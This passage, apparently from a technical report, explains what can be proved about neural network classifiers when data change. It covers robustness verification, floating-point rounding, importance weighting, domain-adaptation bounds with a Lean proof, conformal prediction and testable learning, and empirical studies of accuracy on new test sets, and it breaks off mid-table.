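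They also certified a linear classifier of 8 × 8 digit images, which requires much simpler mathematics. The lead of the correct label over any other label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Changing every input by at most ε can reduce this lead by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the label cannot change if the lead is larger than that. The classifier labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them for ε = 0.02, in about 0.03 milliseconds each.

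### Rounding

The usual 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits. With them, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 if the computer adds first, because rounding removes the 1, and 1 if it subtracts first. The order of additions in a network depends on the hardware, the software library, and how many images the computer processes at once. One network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same image.

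Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neglecting floating-point errors can make a verifier's guarantees false. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't fully solve the problem, because a verifier can correctly bound the ideal real-number output and still fail to bound what the deployed network computes (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Both teams searched for failures deliberately, so their results don't show how often a guarantee fails by accident.

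Small discrepancies arise even without an attacker. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organizers therefore specified one software version for checking counterexamples. A counterexample that works in that version only with a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but cannot overturn another tool's claim to have proved the property.

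All this matters most when a guarantee holds only narrowly. In the two-input network above, the score is always at least 0.2, and rounding in a handful of operations changes it by less than a millionth. A network with millions of operations needs a proper error analysis, for which there are several approaches:

- The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) has a mode that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes its bounds valid for real-number arithmetic, but the mode doesn't run on GPUs.
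- Some researchers write the network as a C program and verify that program, because ONNX files omit details of the implementation, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out.
- Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will have to assume a good deal about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations.

Theorems about learning algorithms have the same difficulty. In Lean Machine Learning's *Practical Algorithms*, Degenne and Rauber remark that they could prove nothing about a bandit algorithm specified with floating-point numbers, because these numbers lack good algebraic properties. They plan to define each algorithm over the real numbers and have Lean automatically translate it into a version that runs. The regret bounds would not apply directly to the translated version, but nobody would have to rewrite the algorithm by hand. They also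 consider proving regret bounds that allow for a small error in every operation. These bounds would cover the running program, but their proofs would be longer.

### Size of network and kind of property

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The share is high partly because the people who propose problems have to fit them into a few hours of computing.

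The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allow just one pixel to change. Vision transformers are closer in design to language models than VGG-16 is. Some appeared in a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but those networks have only five inputs. The vision transformers that classify whole images had at most 76,000 parameters, and their proposers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The smaller LLaMA2 model, with 7 billion parameters, is roughly 100,000 times as large. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds.

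Robustness also reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained to be certifiable. Each color value has 256 levels, so a limit of 2/255 allows it to change by up to two levels.

| Images and limit | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
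| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

For comparison, the Inception network in the random-label study reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2016 without any guarantee. The wider network has lower certified accuracy at 2/255 but may be more robust. If all the undecided images turned out to be safe, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%, against 72.62% for the narrower network.

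Each certificate is a proof about one image, but the share of new images that will have a certificate is an estimate. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is again 1.36 percentage points, under the same assumptions as in the street camera's test.

Verifiers can prove other properties if someone can write them as inequalities on a network's inputs and outputs. For example, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, using five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can state ranges for these numbers, so a proof can cover a whole class of encounters. Engineers can't define the set of pictures that contain a pedestrian by stating ranges of pixel values, so verifiers of image classifiers work with small neighborhoods around pictures that someone has already labeled.

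### Fog, new cameras and new users

Suppose the street camera's classifier has a certificate for one image that covers changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel. Fog that mixes in 30% white turns a pixel of brightness 50 into 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 255 = 111.5. That change is about thirty times the limit, so the certificate doesn't cover the foggy image.

Raising the limit far enough to include all such changes would make certification impossible. With a limit of 128 levels, the set around every image includes the same uniform gray picture, so a network certified on both a pedestrian and an empty street would have to give that picture two different labels.

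Describing fog by a formula is more promising, for example by replacing each pixel p with (1 − t)p + 255t, where t ranges from 0 to 0.3. The set of inputs then has one unknown instead of thousands, so a verifier may well be able to handle it. The proof would cover fog that follows the formula. Real fog gets thicker with distance, blurs edges and scatters the light of headlamps, and we can find out only from photographs whether the formula is close enough. Similarly, when a theorem covers a set of distributions instead of a set of inputs, someone still has to find out whether the real distribution belongs to the set.

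Two of the competition's benchmarks use changes closer to natural ones, but each still covers a narrow range. One uses a generative model that slants handwritten digits, and a proof covers the images this model produces for a range of settings. Checking whether the model can produce a particular person's slanted handwriting requires samples of that handwriting. The other benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimeter and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. A technician who replaces a camera will not position it that precisely, and the new camera may also have a different lens and sensor.

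One example is a classifier that detects when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. Each box in the benchmark is the smallest one that contains a known question and its generated variants, which are misspelled or reworded. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box "yes". A computer can check whether a new user's sentence falls inside one of the boxes, but finding out how often the questions of teenagers or second-language speakers do so requires collecting their questions. A box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, and for those the certified label is wrong.

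## What can be proved when the data change

A chatbot's operators can easily collect new users' questions, because the software records them, but labeling the questions takes people's time. The operators therefore have labeled examples from an old distribution and only unlabeled inputs from a new one. Several theorems bound a predictor's risk on the new distribution from these two samples. A short argument shows why each theorem needs a further premise.

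### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the newcomer on the island has tasted only red papayas, and a new market sells only green ones. In world A every green papaya is tasty, and in world B none is. The red papayas taste the same in both worlds, and the green ones look and feel the same. So a learning algorithm given the tastes of the red papayas and the softness of the green ones gets the same data in both worlds and returns the same predictor.

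For any green papaya, that predictor is right in exactly one world, so

> error rate in world A + error rate in world B = 1

and at least one of the two rates is 1/2 or more. The same holds for any way of labeling the new inputs and its exact opposite. Tossing a coin for each papaya has an expected error rate of 1/2 in both worlds, so no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing. A larger sample of unlabeled green papayas doesn't help. If only a share s of the new inputs is open to doubt in this way, the error rate is still at least s/2 in one of the worlds.

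Lean could easily check this argument, since it only counts mistakes. The argument also works when the new inputs look exactly like the old ones. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) use a version in which the inputs follow the same distribution as before but all the labels are reversed, so comparing the inputs does not reveal the change.

They call this case contrived, and a complete reversal must be rare. Partial reversals are easier to find. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud detection, where criminals keep changing tactics to get past the detector. A pattern of payments that used to indicate an honest customer may then indicate a thief.

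Any useful theorem about new data needs a premise that rules out one of the two worlds. Unlabeled inputs can't provide evidence for that premise, because they are the same in both worlds.

### Reweighting the old data

The usual premise is *unchanged labeling*, which means that an input has the same label probabilities in both distributions. Only the frequencies of the inputs may differ. One can then correct for the difference by giving each old example a weight:

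> w(x) = probability of x in the new distribution / probability of x in the old one
>
> risk on new data = average of w(x) × loss over the old distribution

The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) presents this identity, known as *importance weighting*. For finitely many inputs, the proof takes one line. An input with old probability p and new probability q contributes p × (q/p) × loss, which is q × loss.

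In the street camera's test, 90% of the images came from daytime, against 50% on the city's street. Day images therefore get the weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9, and night images get 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose the 380 mistakes in the test were 180 on the 9,000 day images and 200 on the 1,000 night images. The weighted error rate is

> (180 × 5/9 + 200 × 5) / 10,000 = (100 + 1,000) / 10,000 = 11%

This is the camera's true error rate on the new street, and the calculation uses no labels from that street. However, the weighting makes the estimate less precise. A single mistake can now count five times, so Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.36 to 6.8 percentage points. The effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of their squares), is a common measure of the lost precision. Here it is 3,600 images instead of 10,000.

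The identity also needs *overlap*, meaning that every input possible in the new distribution was possible in the old one. If the developers had tested only on day images, calculating the weight for night images would involve dividing by zero, which gives 0 in Lean. The formula would then leave out every mistake at night and give an error rate of 0.5 × 2% = 1%. The general identity is false without overlap, so a Lean proof needs overlap as a premise.

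In practice, developers have to estimate the weights. Early methods estimated the two distributions separately and divided one by the other. Later, estimating the ratio directly became the dominant strategy, according to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026). One way to do this is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Mittal and Gupta do in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026). If we mix equal numbers of images from the camera's test and from the new street, a night image comes from the new street with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6. The odds are 5 to 1, so the weight is 5. For a day image the odds are 5 to 9, so the weight is 5/9.

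This works well because the weights depend on one simple feature, the time of day. Without such a pattern, estimating them can take an enormous amount of data. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, half labeled 0 and half labeled 1 with no discernible pattern. The old distribution covers all of them evenly, while the new one evenly covers only those with one of the labels. Both premises hold, and every new input has a weight of 2. A single label from the new data would show which constant answer, "always 0" or "always 1", is perfect there. Without it, a learner needs a new input that also appears among the labeled old ones, and with 100 inputs of each kind the chance of that is at most 1%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem by Ben-David and Urner showing that the flexibility of the class of predictors does not by itself limit how much data is required.

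Unlabeled images from the new street are enough to estimate the weights and look for gaps in the overlap. To check whether labeling is unchanged, someone has to label new images and see, for example, whether the classifier still errs on about 20% of those taken at night.

### A bound with a hidden term

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound in 2010 that allows the labeling to change. It applies to every classifier h in a class:

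> error on new data ≤ error on old data + d/2 + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the two sets of inputs look to this class. To compute d/2, take any two classifiers in the class and find the share of old inputs, and of new inputs, on which they disagree. The largest difference between these shares, over all pairs, is d/2. The other term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the class achieves. If h* is that classifier, the proof has three steps:

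1. On a new input, h can err only if h* errs or the two disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs.
2. That rate is at most d/2 higher than their rate of disagreement on old inputs.
3. On an old input, the two can disagree only if one of them errs. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors.

Adding these up gives the bound. With Mathlib loaded, a single tactic can do the addition in Lean:

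```lean
theorem shift_bound (oldErr newErr oldDis newDis oldBest newBest halfD : ℝ)
    (h1 : newErr ≤ newBest + newDis)
    (h2 : newDis ≤ oldDis + halfD)
    (h3 : oldDis ≤ oldErr + oldBest) :
    newErr ≤ oldErr + halfD + (oldBest + newBest) := by linarith
```

`h1`, `h2` and `h3` are not hard to prove from definitions of these rates. Lean libraries already contain much of what is needed to bound the old error from a training sample. For example, FormalSLT, a learning-theory library listed on Reservoir as *formal slt*, has modules for PAC-Bayes bounds and for bounds based on VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility.

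The bound can be very loose. Suppose the camera's class contains two classifiers that disagree only about night images. They disagree on 10% of the old images and 50% of the new ones, so d/2 is 0.4, and the limit on the new error is 3.8% + 40% + λ. The actual new error is 11%. A simpler bound in Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, adds twice the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. That would add 80 percentage points here. The divergence d is often smaller because it ignores changes that no pair of classifiers in the class can detect, but all the algorithms for computing it that Klivans and colleagues knew of took exponential time, even for linear classifiers.

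λ depends on the new labels, so faster computers would not help determine it without them. In the earlier case where the inputs keep their distribution, and with a class that contains the old labeling rule, λ is 0 if the new labels follow the same rule. If the new labels are all reversed, λ is 1, because any classifier that is right about an input under one labeling is wrong about it under the other. The bound holds and the unlabeled data are the same in both cases.

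There can still be good reasons to expect a small λ. People recognize pedestrians both by day and by night, so a rule that works for both exists, though a particular class of networks may not contain one. Labeled images from the new street would help to estimate λ, but anyone who has them can also measure the classifier's error there directly, and Hoeffding's inequality would usually give a much tighter bound on that error.

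### Worst cases within a chosen distance

One can bound the risk over a whole set of distributions instead of estimating the new one. If the camera's error rate stays at 2% by day and 20% at night, and a share s of the images is taken at night, its overall error rate is 2% + 18% × s. The error rate is therefore at most 12.8% on any street where at most 60% of the images are taken at night, but someone has to choose that 60% limit.

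For changes that have no such simple description, researchers often use the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the smallest average distance over which one has to move the inputs of one distribution to turn it into the other. Suppose that each image keeps its label and that the images change by an average of at most ρ. If the loss never changes by more than L times the change in the image, then

> average loss on new data ≤ average loss on old data + ρL

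If the average loss is 4%, the data change by five brightness levels, and the loss rises by at most one percentage point per level (L = 0.01), the new average loss is at most 9%. A verifier can often compute L for a particular network, so this bound extends the certificates for single images to whole distributions. The bound requires a loss that changes gradually, so it does not apply to a count of wrong labels.

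*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states such a bound but assumes unchanged labeling, as importance weighting does, instead of assuming that each image keeps its label as it moves. The theorem is false as stated. A classifier that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is a counterexample. If pedestrians appear in 10% of day images and 60% of night images, its error rate is 15% on the old mix and 35% on the new one. Because its answer never changes, L is 0, so the theorem would limit the new error to 15%.

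The mistake is in a step that compares the expected loss at two images but uses the label probabilities of the first image for both. A proof assistant would have rejected this step. Adding a premise about how quickly the label probabilities change between similar images would repair the theorem. Whether that premise holds depends on the streets themselves, so no verifier can check it from the network's weights.

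In the paper, a designer can prescribe the radius ρ, or someone can estimate an upper limit from data. With a prescribed radius, users still have to find out whether their own distribution lies within it. An estimate requires a sample of the new inputs, so a radius estimated in summer may be too small for winter. Choosing a very large radius to be safe has a drawback, because the worst case never improves as the radius grows (*A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2026). With a radius of zero, the worst case is the average over the sample.

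### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels for each input, such as "pedestrian", "no pedestrian" or both, and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. It needs a *calibration sample* of n labeled examples that played no part in training. Each example gets a score that is high when its true label looks implausible to the model. For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is

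> q = the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most q. With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest calibration score. The score of the new input's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores (these 99 and its own), so with probability at least 90% it is one of the 90 smallest and the set contains that label.

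This proof holds for any model, however inaccurate, but it assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but calibration images from one street and a new image from another usually aren't. The coverage is also only an average. Sets that always contain the true label for daytime images and never for nighttime ones have 90% coverage in the developers' test and 50% on the city's street.

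*SoK*, a 2026 survey of formal methods for fact-checking, compares conformal prediction with formal verification. Conformal prediction gives a probabilistic guarantee under an assumption about the data, while verification gives a guarantee for every case within an explicit model, and neither is a weaker version of the other.

Weights can repair the coverage in the same way that they repair an error rate. Mittal and Gupta tested this with a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will record after the next movement. They used 192 recorded steps of real robot arms picking, pushing and folding. Their old distribution favored small movements and the new one favored large movements, which the model predicts less well. For the largest shift, they compared several ways of building 90% sets:

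| Method | Coverage on the new distribution |
|---|---|
| No weights | 55.0% |
| Exact weights | 91.0% |
| Weights learned from unlabeled inputs | 90.9% |
| Learned weights, with none above 5 | 83.8% |

Limiting the weights raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but it calibrated the sets for the wrong distribution. The paper's bound shows that such errors lower coverage by at most the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. For the learned weights that distance was 0.9 points, which guarantees coverage of at least 89.1%.

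Both distributions in this experiment came from the same 192 steps, so overlap and unchanged labeling held by construction. On a real robot, a new controller might also wear out a joint or encounter unfamiliar objects, and the same movement could then have a different result.

Mittal and Gupta checked part of their theory in Lean for distributions with finitely many outcomes, including the identity behind the weights and the bound on errors in learning them. They assumed the theorem that weighted conformal sets have the right coverage, which Tibshirani and colleagues proved on paper in 2019. Formalizing that proof would remove this premise, but the premise that labeling stays unchanged can't be removed this way.

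Another Lean project closely mixes the two kinds of premise. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions made in stages, such as setting stock levels along a supply chain. Each stage calibrates its threshold on the cases that passed the earlier stages. Reusing one calibration sample for all the stages can break exchangeability, because a calibration case may have set the threshold that it then passed, while a new case did not influence the threshold. In one example, with 40 calibration cases and two stages that should each pass half of the cases, the coverage is 10/41, or 24.4%, instead of at least 25%. Using a fresh calibration sample for each stage restores the guarantee.

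The paper's appendix lists what Lean checked for each result. For the main coverage theorem, Lean checked the arithmetic of the ranks, but the Lean theorem has as a premise that the surviving cases are exchangeable. The paper proves this only by hand, assuming independent sampling. The premise therefore combines a mathematical step that could be formalized with a claim about how the cases arose, which only an investigation of the supply chain could support.

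If the shift is completely unknown, the remedy is a labeled sample from the new population, which Zhou and colleagues require. With that sample, standard conformal prediction has the right average coverage regardless of how the old data arose. Their method aims to make the prediction sets more reliable where the old model is weak. It uses half of the new sample to train an *audit model*, which predicts whether the old model's answer is correct. It uses the other half to calibrate prediction sets based on both models.

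Nine new labeled images are enough for 90% coverage if the threshold is set to the largest of their scores. But this 90% is an average over possible samples as well as over new images. If scores have no ties, the chance that a sample of nine gives a threshold with coverage below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. If the street changes again after calibration, the guarantee no longer holds, and someone has to label more images.

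### Testing whether an assumption holds

With the methods so far, users must decide whether the premises are plausible. In *testable learning*, the algorithm checks some of the premises and returns no answer if the check fails.

*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced the idea for data without distribution shift. Many fast learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels are guaranteed to work only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. No test on a finite sample can establish that they do. For example, a distribution could pick points at random from a list of 10³⁰ points drawn in advance from a Gaussian. A sample of a million points from it would almost certainly contain no repeats and would look just like a Gaussian sample. Yet the two distributions are as far apart as possible in total variation, because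 a true Gaussian has probability zero of producing any point on the list.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore test only what the learning algorithm needs. They require a pair of programs, a tester and a learner, with two properties:

- It is unlikely that the tester accepts the data and the learner then returns a predictor that violates its guarantee.
- If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

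The distribution based on the long list may pass the test, and this does no harm, since the learner's guarantee holds for it too.

The main example is the *halfspace*, a linear classifier that outputs "yes" on one side of a flat boundary. The tester computes the data's low-degree *moments*, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, such as x₁² or x₁x₂x₃, and compares them with those of a Gaussian. If the moments match closely enough, low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well on these data, and the learner fits such a polynomial. For a fixed accuracy, the running time is a power of the number of coordinates, as it is for the best algorithms that assume Gaussian data without testing for it.

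For some other classes, such as convex sets in n dimensions, testing takes far longer than learning. A known algorithm learns convex sets from Gaussian inputs in time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √n, ignoring smaller factors. Any tester and learner together need time exponential in n rather than √n.

### Rejecting new data

Klivans and colleagues extended testable learning to distribution shift. Their algorithm receives labeled old examples and unlabeled new inputs. It either rejects the new data or returns a predictor, under two conditions that each hold with high probability:

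- *Soundness*: if it returns a predictor, the predictor's error on the new distribution is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it returns a predictor.

For example, suppose a papaya is tasty exactly when its softness exceeds some unknown value. In the old sample, every papaya with softness 4.0 or less was bad and every one with 4.2 or more was tasty. The unknown value must therefore lie between 4.0 and 4.2, and a predictor that uses 4.1 can be wrong only about papayas in that range. The newcomer now measures the softness of 1,000 papayas from a new market without tasting any. If 10 of them fall in the range, the predictor is wrong about at most 1% of the sample and, by Hoeffding's inequality, at most about 5% of the whole market. If 600 fall in the range, the algorithm rejects the market.

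The predictor can be accurate even if the new market is very different from the old one. If all the new papayas are very soft, it is right about every one, although a general measure of distance between the markets would be large. But the calculation assumes that the same softness rule holds in both markets. If the new market sells a variety that is tasty only when hard, the algorithm still accepts the data, and the predictor is wrong about nearly every papaya.

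With many features, the range of doubt can be too large or too hard to compute, and the algorithm compares moments instead. It rejects if the low-degree moments of the new inputs differ from those of the old distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p to the old labels, coded as +1 and −1, and predicts the sign of p. The proof requires that the true labeling rule f lie between two other low-degree polynomials that are close together on average over the old distribution:

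1. On the old inputs, p is close to f because the algorithm fitted it to the labels, and f is close to the lower of the two polynomials. So p is close to that polynomial as well.
2. The squared difference of two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, p is also close to the lower polynomial on the new inputs, and the two outer polynomials are close to each other there.
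3. The rule f lies between the outer polynomials at every input, old or new. So p must be close to f on the new inputs, although nobody has seen their labels.
4. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1. The error rate is therefore at most the average squared difference.

The argument consists mostly of inequalities between averages, which suit Lean well. Running the algorithm can be harder, because 100 features have about 4.6 million moments of degree four or less.

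Some premises of an ordinary learning theorem have now become tests, and others have not.

| Premise | Status in this method |
|---|---|
| The new inputs resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the predictor | Tested on unlabeled new inputs |
| The old inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian | Assumed, though for some classes a further test can replace it |
| One rule from the class labels both old and new inputs | Assumed |
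| Both samples are independent draws | Assumed |

If no rule in the class is perfect on both distributions, a guarantee is still possible, but the error bound grows with λ, the same hidden term as in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. For the moment-matching algorithm, the bound is 32λ + ε. If the best rule errs on 1% of the old data and 1% of the new, λ is 2% and the bound is more than 64%, which is too high to be useful. Better algorithms may reduce the factor of 32, but Klivans and colleagues use the argument with the reversed labels to prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

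As with ordinary testable learning, the running time and number of examples needed depend heavily on the class. For halfspaces, decision trees and several other classes, the paper gives algorithms that run in reasonable time when the accuracy required is not too high. For convex sets, any algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04d) old or new examples when the number of features d is large, or about a trillion when d = 1,000.

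Completeness is a weak guarantee because it allows an algorithm to reject any new data whose distribution differs at all from the old one. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives algorithms that must also accept distributions close to the old one. Users may also prefer to reject only the strange inputs and keep the predictions for the rest. Such an algorithm must reject few inputs from the old distribution and rarely accept a new input that it mislabels.

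Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that learning with the option to reject a whole data set and learning with the option to reject individual inputs are equally hard, up to a reasonable factor in running time, if the algorithm has to work for every old distribution. An algorithm that rejects a whole data set has found some difference between old and new inputs, which suggests how to use it to reject individual inputs. Running it repeatedly on parts of the data divides the inputs into regions that the algorithm accepts, regions with almost only old inputs, and regions with almost only new ones. The combined method rejects only the inputs in the last group.

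Because of this equivalence, an efficient method for halfspaces that makes no assumptions about the old distribution would also solve a well-known problem in learning theory that was still open when the paper appeared in May 2026. This difficulty disappears if, before seeing the new data, the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. In the papaya example, the newcomer would taste fruit with softness 4.1, then 4.05 or 4.15, and so on, until the range of doubt is tiny. The newcomer would then know the old market's rule almost exactly, but would still have to taste some papayas from the new market to find out whether the rule holds there.

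## Claims about new data that need experiments

A Lean theorem about distribution shift applies to every pair of distributions that meets its premises. To apply it to new data, someone has to specify the new distribution. One claim is that an image classifier will do as well on new photographs as on its test set, provided they are the same kind of photograph. Nobody has specified which photographs are of the same kind, or how often each sort occurs. The claim is true for some distributions that fit the description and false for others, so there is no definite statement to prove. Researchers can still test the claim by experiment, because they need only a procedure for collecting photographs.

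### Rebuilding two test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They remark that researchers "typically lack a precise definition of either distribution", old or new. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two team members labeled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. They then paid online workers to select the photographs that showed a given object, and kept 10,000.

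Every model did worse on the new images.

| Test | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network on the original test | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| | ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

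With 10,000 images, chance accounts for a difference of about one percentage point, far less than the drops on ImageNet. An obvious suspect was the reuse of the old test sets, since researchers had tuned their models on the same images for almost ten years. If that were the cause, the latest models should have lost the most, because they benefited from the most tuning. In fact they lost the least. The scores lie close to two straight lines:

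> CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
>
> ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test therefore came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. These results support using benchmarks to compare models, but reuse of the old test sets could still have inflated every score by the same amount. Ruling that out would require images that the original collectors had set aside at random, and Recht and colleagues knew of none.

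The researchers found better evidence for another explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. They knew what share of the workers had picked each photograph as an example of its category. They used these shares to build three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and removed incorrect labels from all three.

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
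|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The range is about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested. A detail of how people chose the photographs therefore affected accuracy about as much as years of research on networks. The first of the three sets came closest to the original images' average share of 71% in the same experiment, yet it produced the largest drop. Recht and colleagues could not explain why its images were harder. For CIFAR-10, they found that people were about as accurate on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the old ones.

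### One line through thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) looked for such lines in many other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. The points fit a straight line best after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the position on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. R², which measures the fit, is 1 if all points lie on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average would.

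| Old data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
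| Wildlife cameras, networks without pretraining | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

In the cases with a precise line, a larger network, longer training or more data from the old distribution moved a model along the line but not off it. After testing a few dozen models on the new data, researchers can therefore get a good estimate of another model's new accuracy from its old accuracy, provided that the model is of a similar kind. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lay on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both tests.

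The bounds in the theory of distribution shift usually allow a wide band of new accuracies and predict no such line. Miller and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about a simplified world. There are two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1, whose inputs follow normal distributions centered at μ and −μ, with spread σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and moves the centers by β in a random direction Δ. For a linear classifier whose weight vector w has length 1,

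> probit of old accuracy = w·μ / σ
>
> probit of new accuracy = (α/γ) × (w·μ / σ) + β(w·Δ) / (γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector, so w·Δ is close to zero and the last term almost vanishes, leaving a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on old data has about 91.9% on new data, and one with 84.1% has about 75.8%.

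Lean could check this argument, but photographs do not follow two normal distributions, and Miller and colleagues offer the theorem only as a candidate explanation. Under the theorem's assumptions, the line breaks down if noise changes the correlations in the inputs. To test this, they added two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. The R² was 0.44 with noise that was independent in every pixel and 0.93 with noise that had the same correlations as the images. This supports the theorem's explanation of one failure, but it does not explain why other shifts produce lines.

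The worst failure in the study was on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumors in samples from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The earlier accuracy would therefore give a new hospital almost no help in choosing among these models.

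Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can make models with higher accuracy on the old data do worse on new data. A model can fit a wrong label by relying on features unrelated to the true label, which may do little harm until those features change. The paper also proves that, for linear classifiers, the error on new data must be large under certain conditions on the noise and the features. To find out whether a real data set meets those conditions, a developer has to examine its labels.

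Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. One of them trains several networks and measures how often they agree on the new inputs. A theorem connects agreement with accuracy if the networks are jointly *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that calibration failed badly on two shifted image collections. Although the theorem therefore didn't apply, agreement still ranked models almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 (1 would be perfect), and the higher figure came from the collection with the worse calibration. The method can't work for every shift, because reversing the labels can change the accuracy without changing the agreement, so its success is an empirical finding about the shifts in the benchmark.

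### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Accuracy on the old data also can't distinguish good networks from bad ones when it is the same for all of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested all 50 on altered images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

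| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
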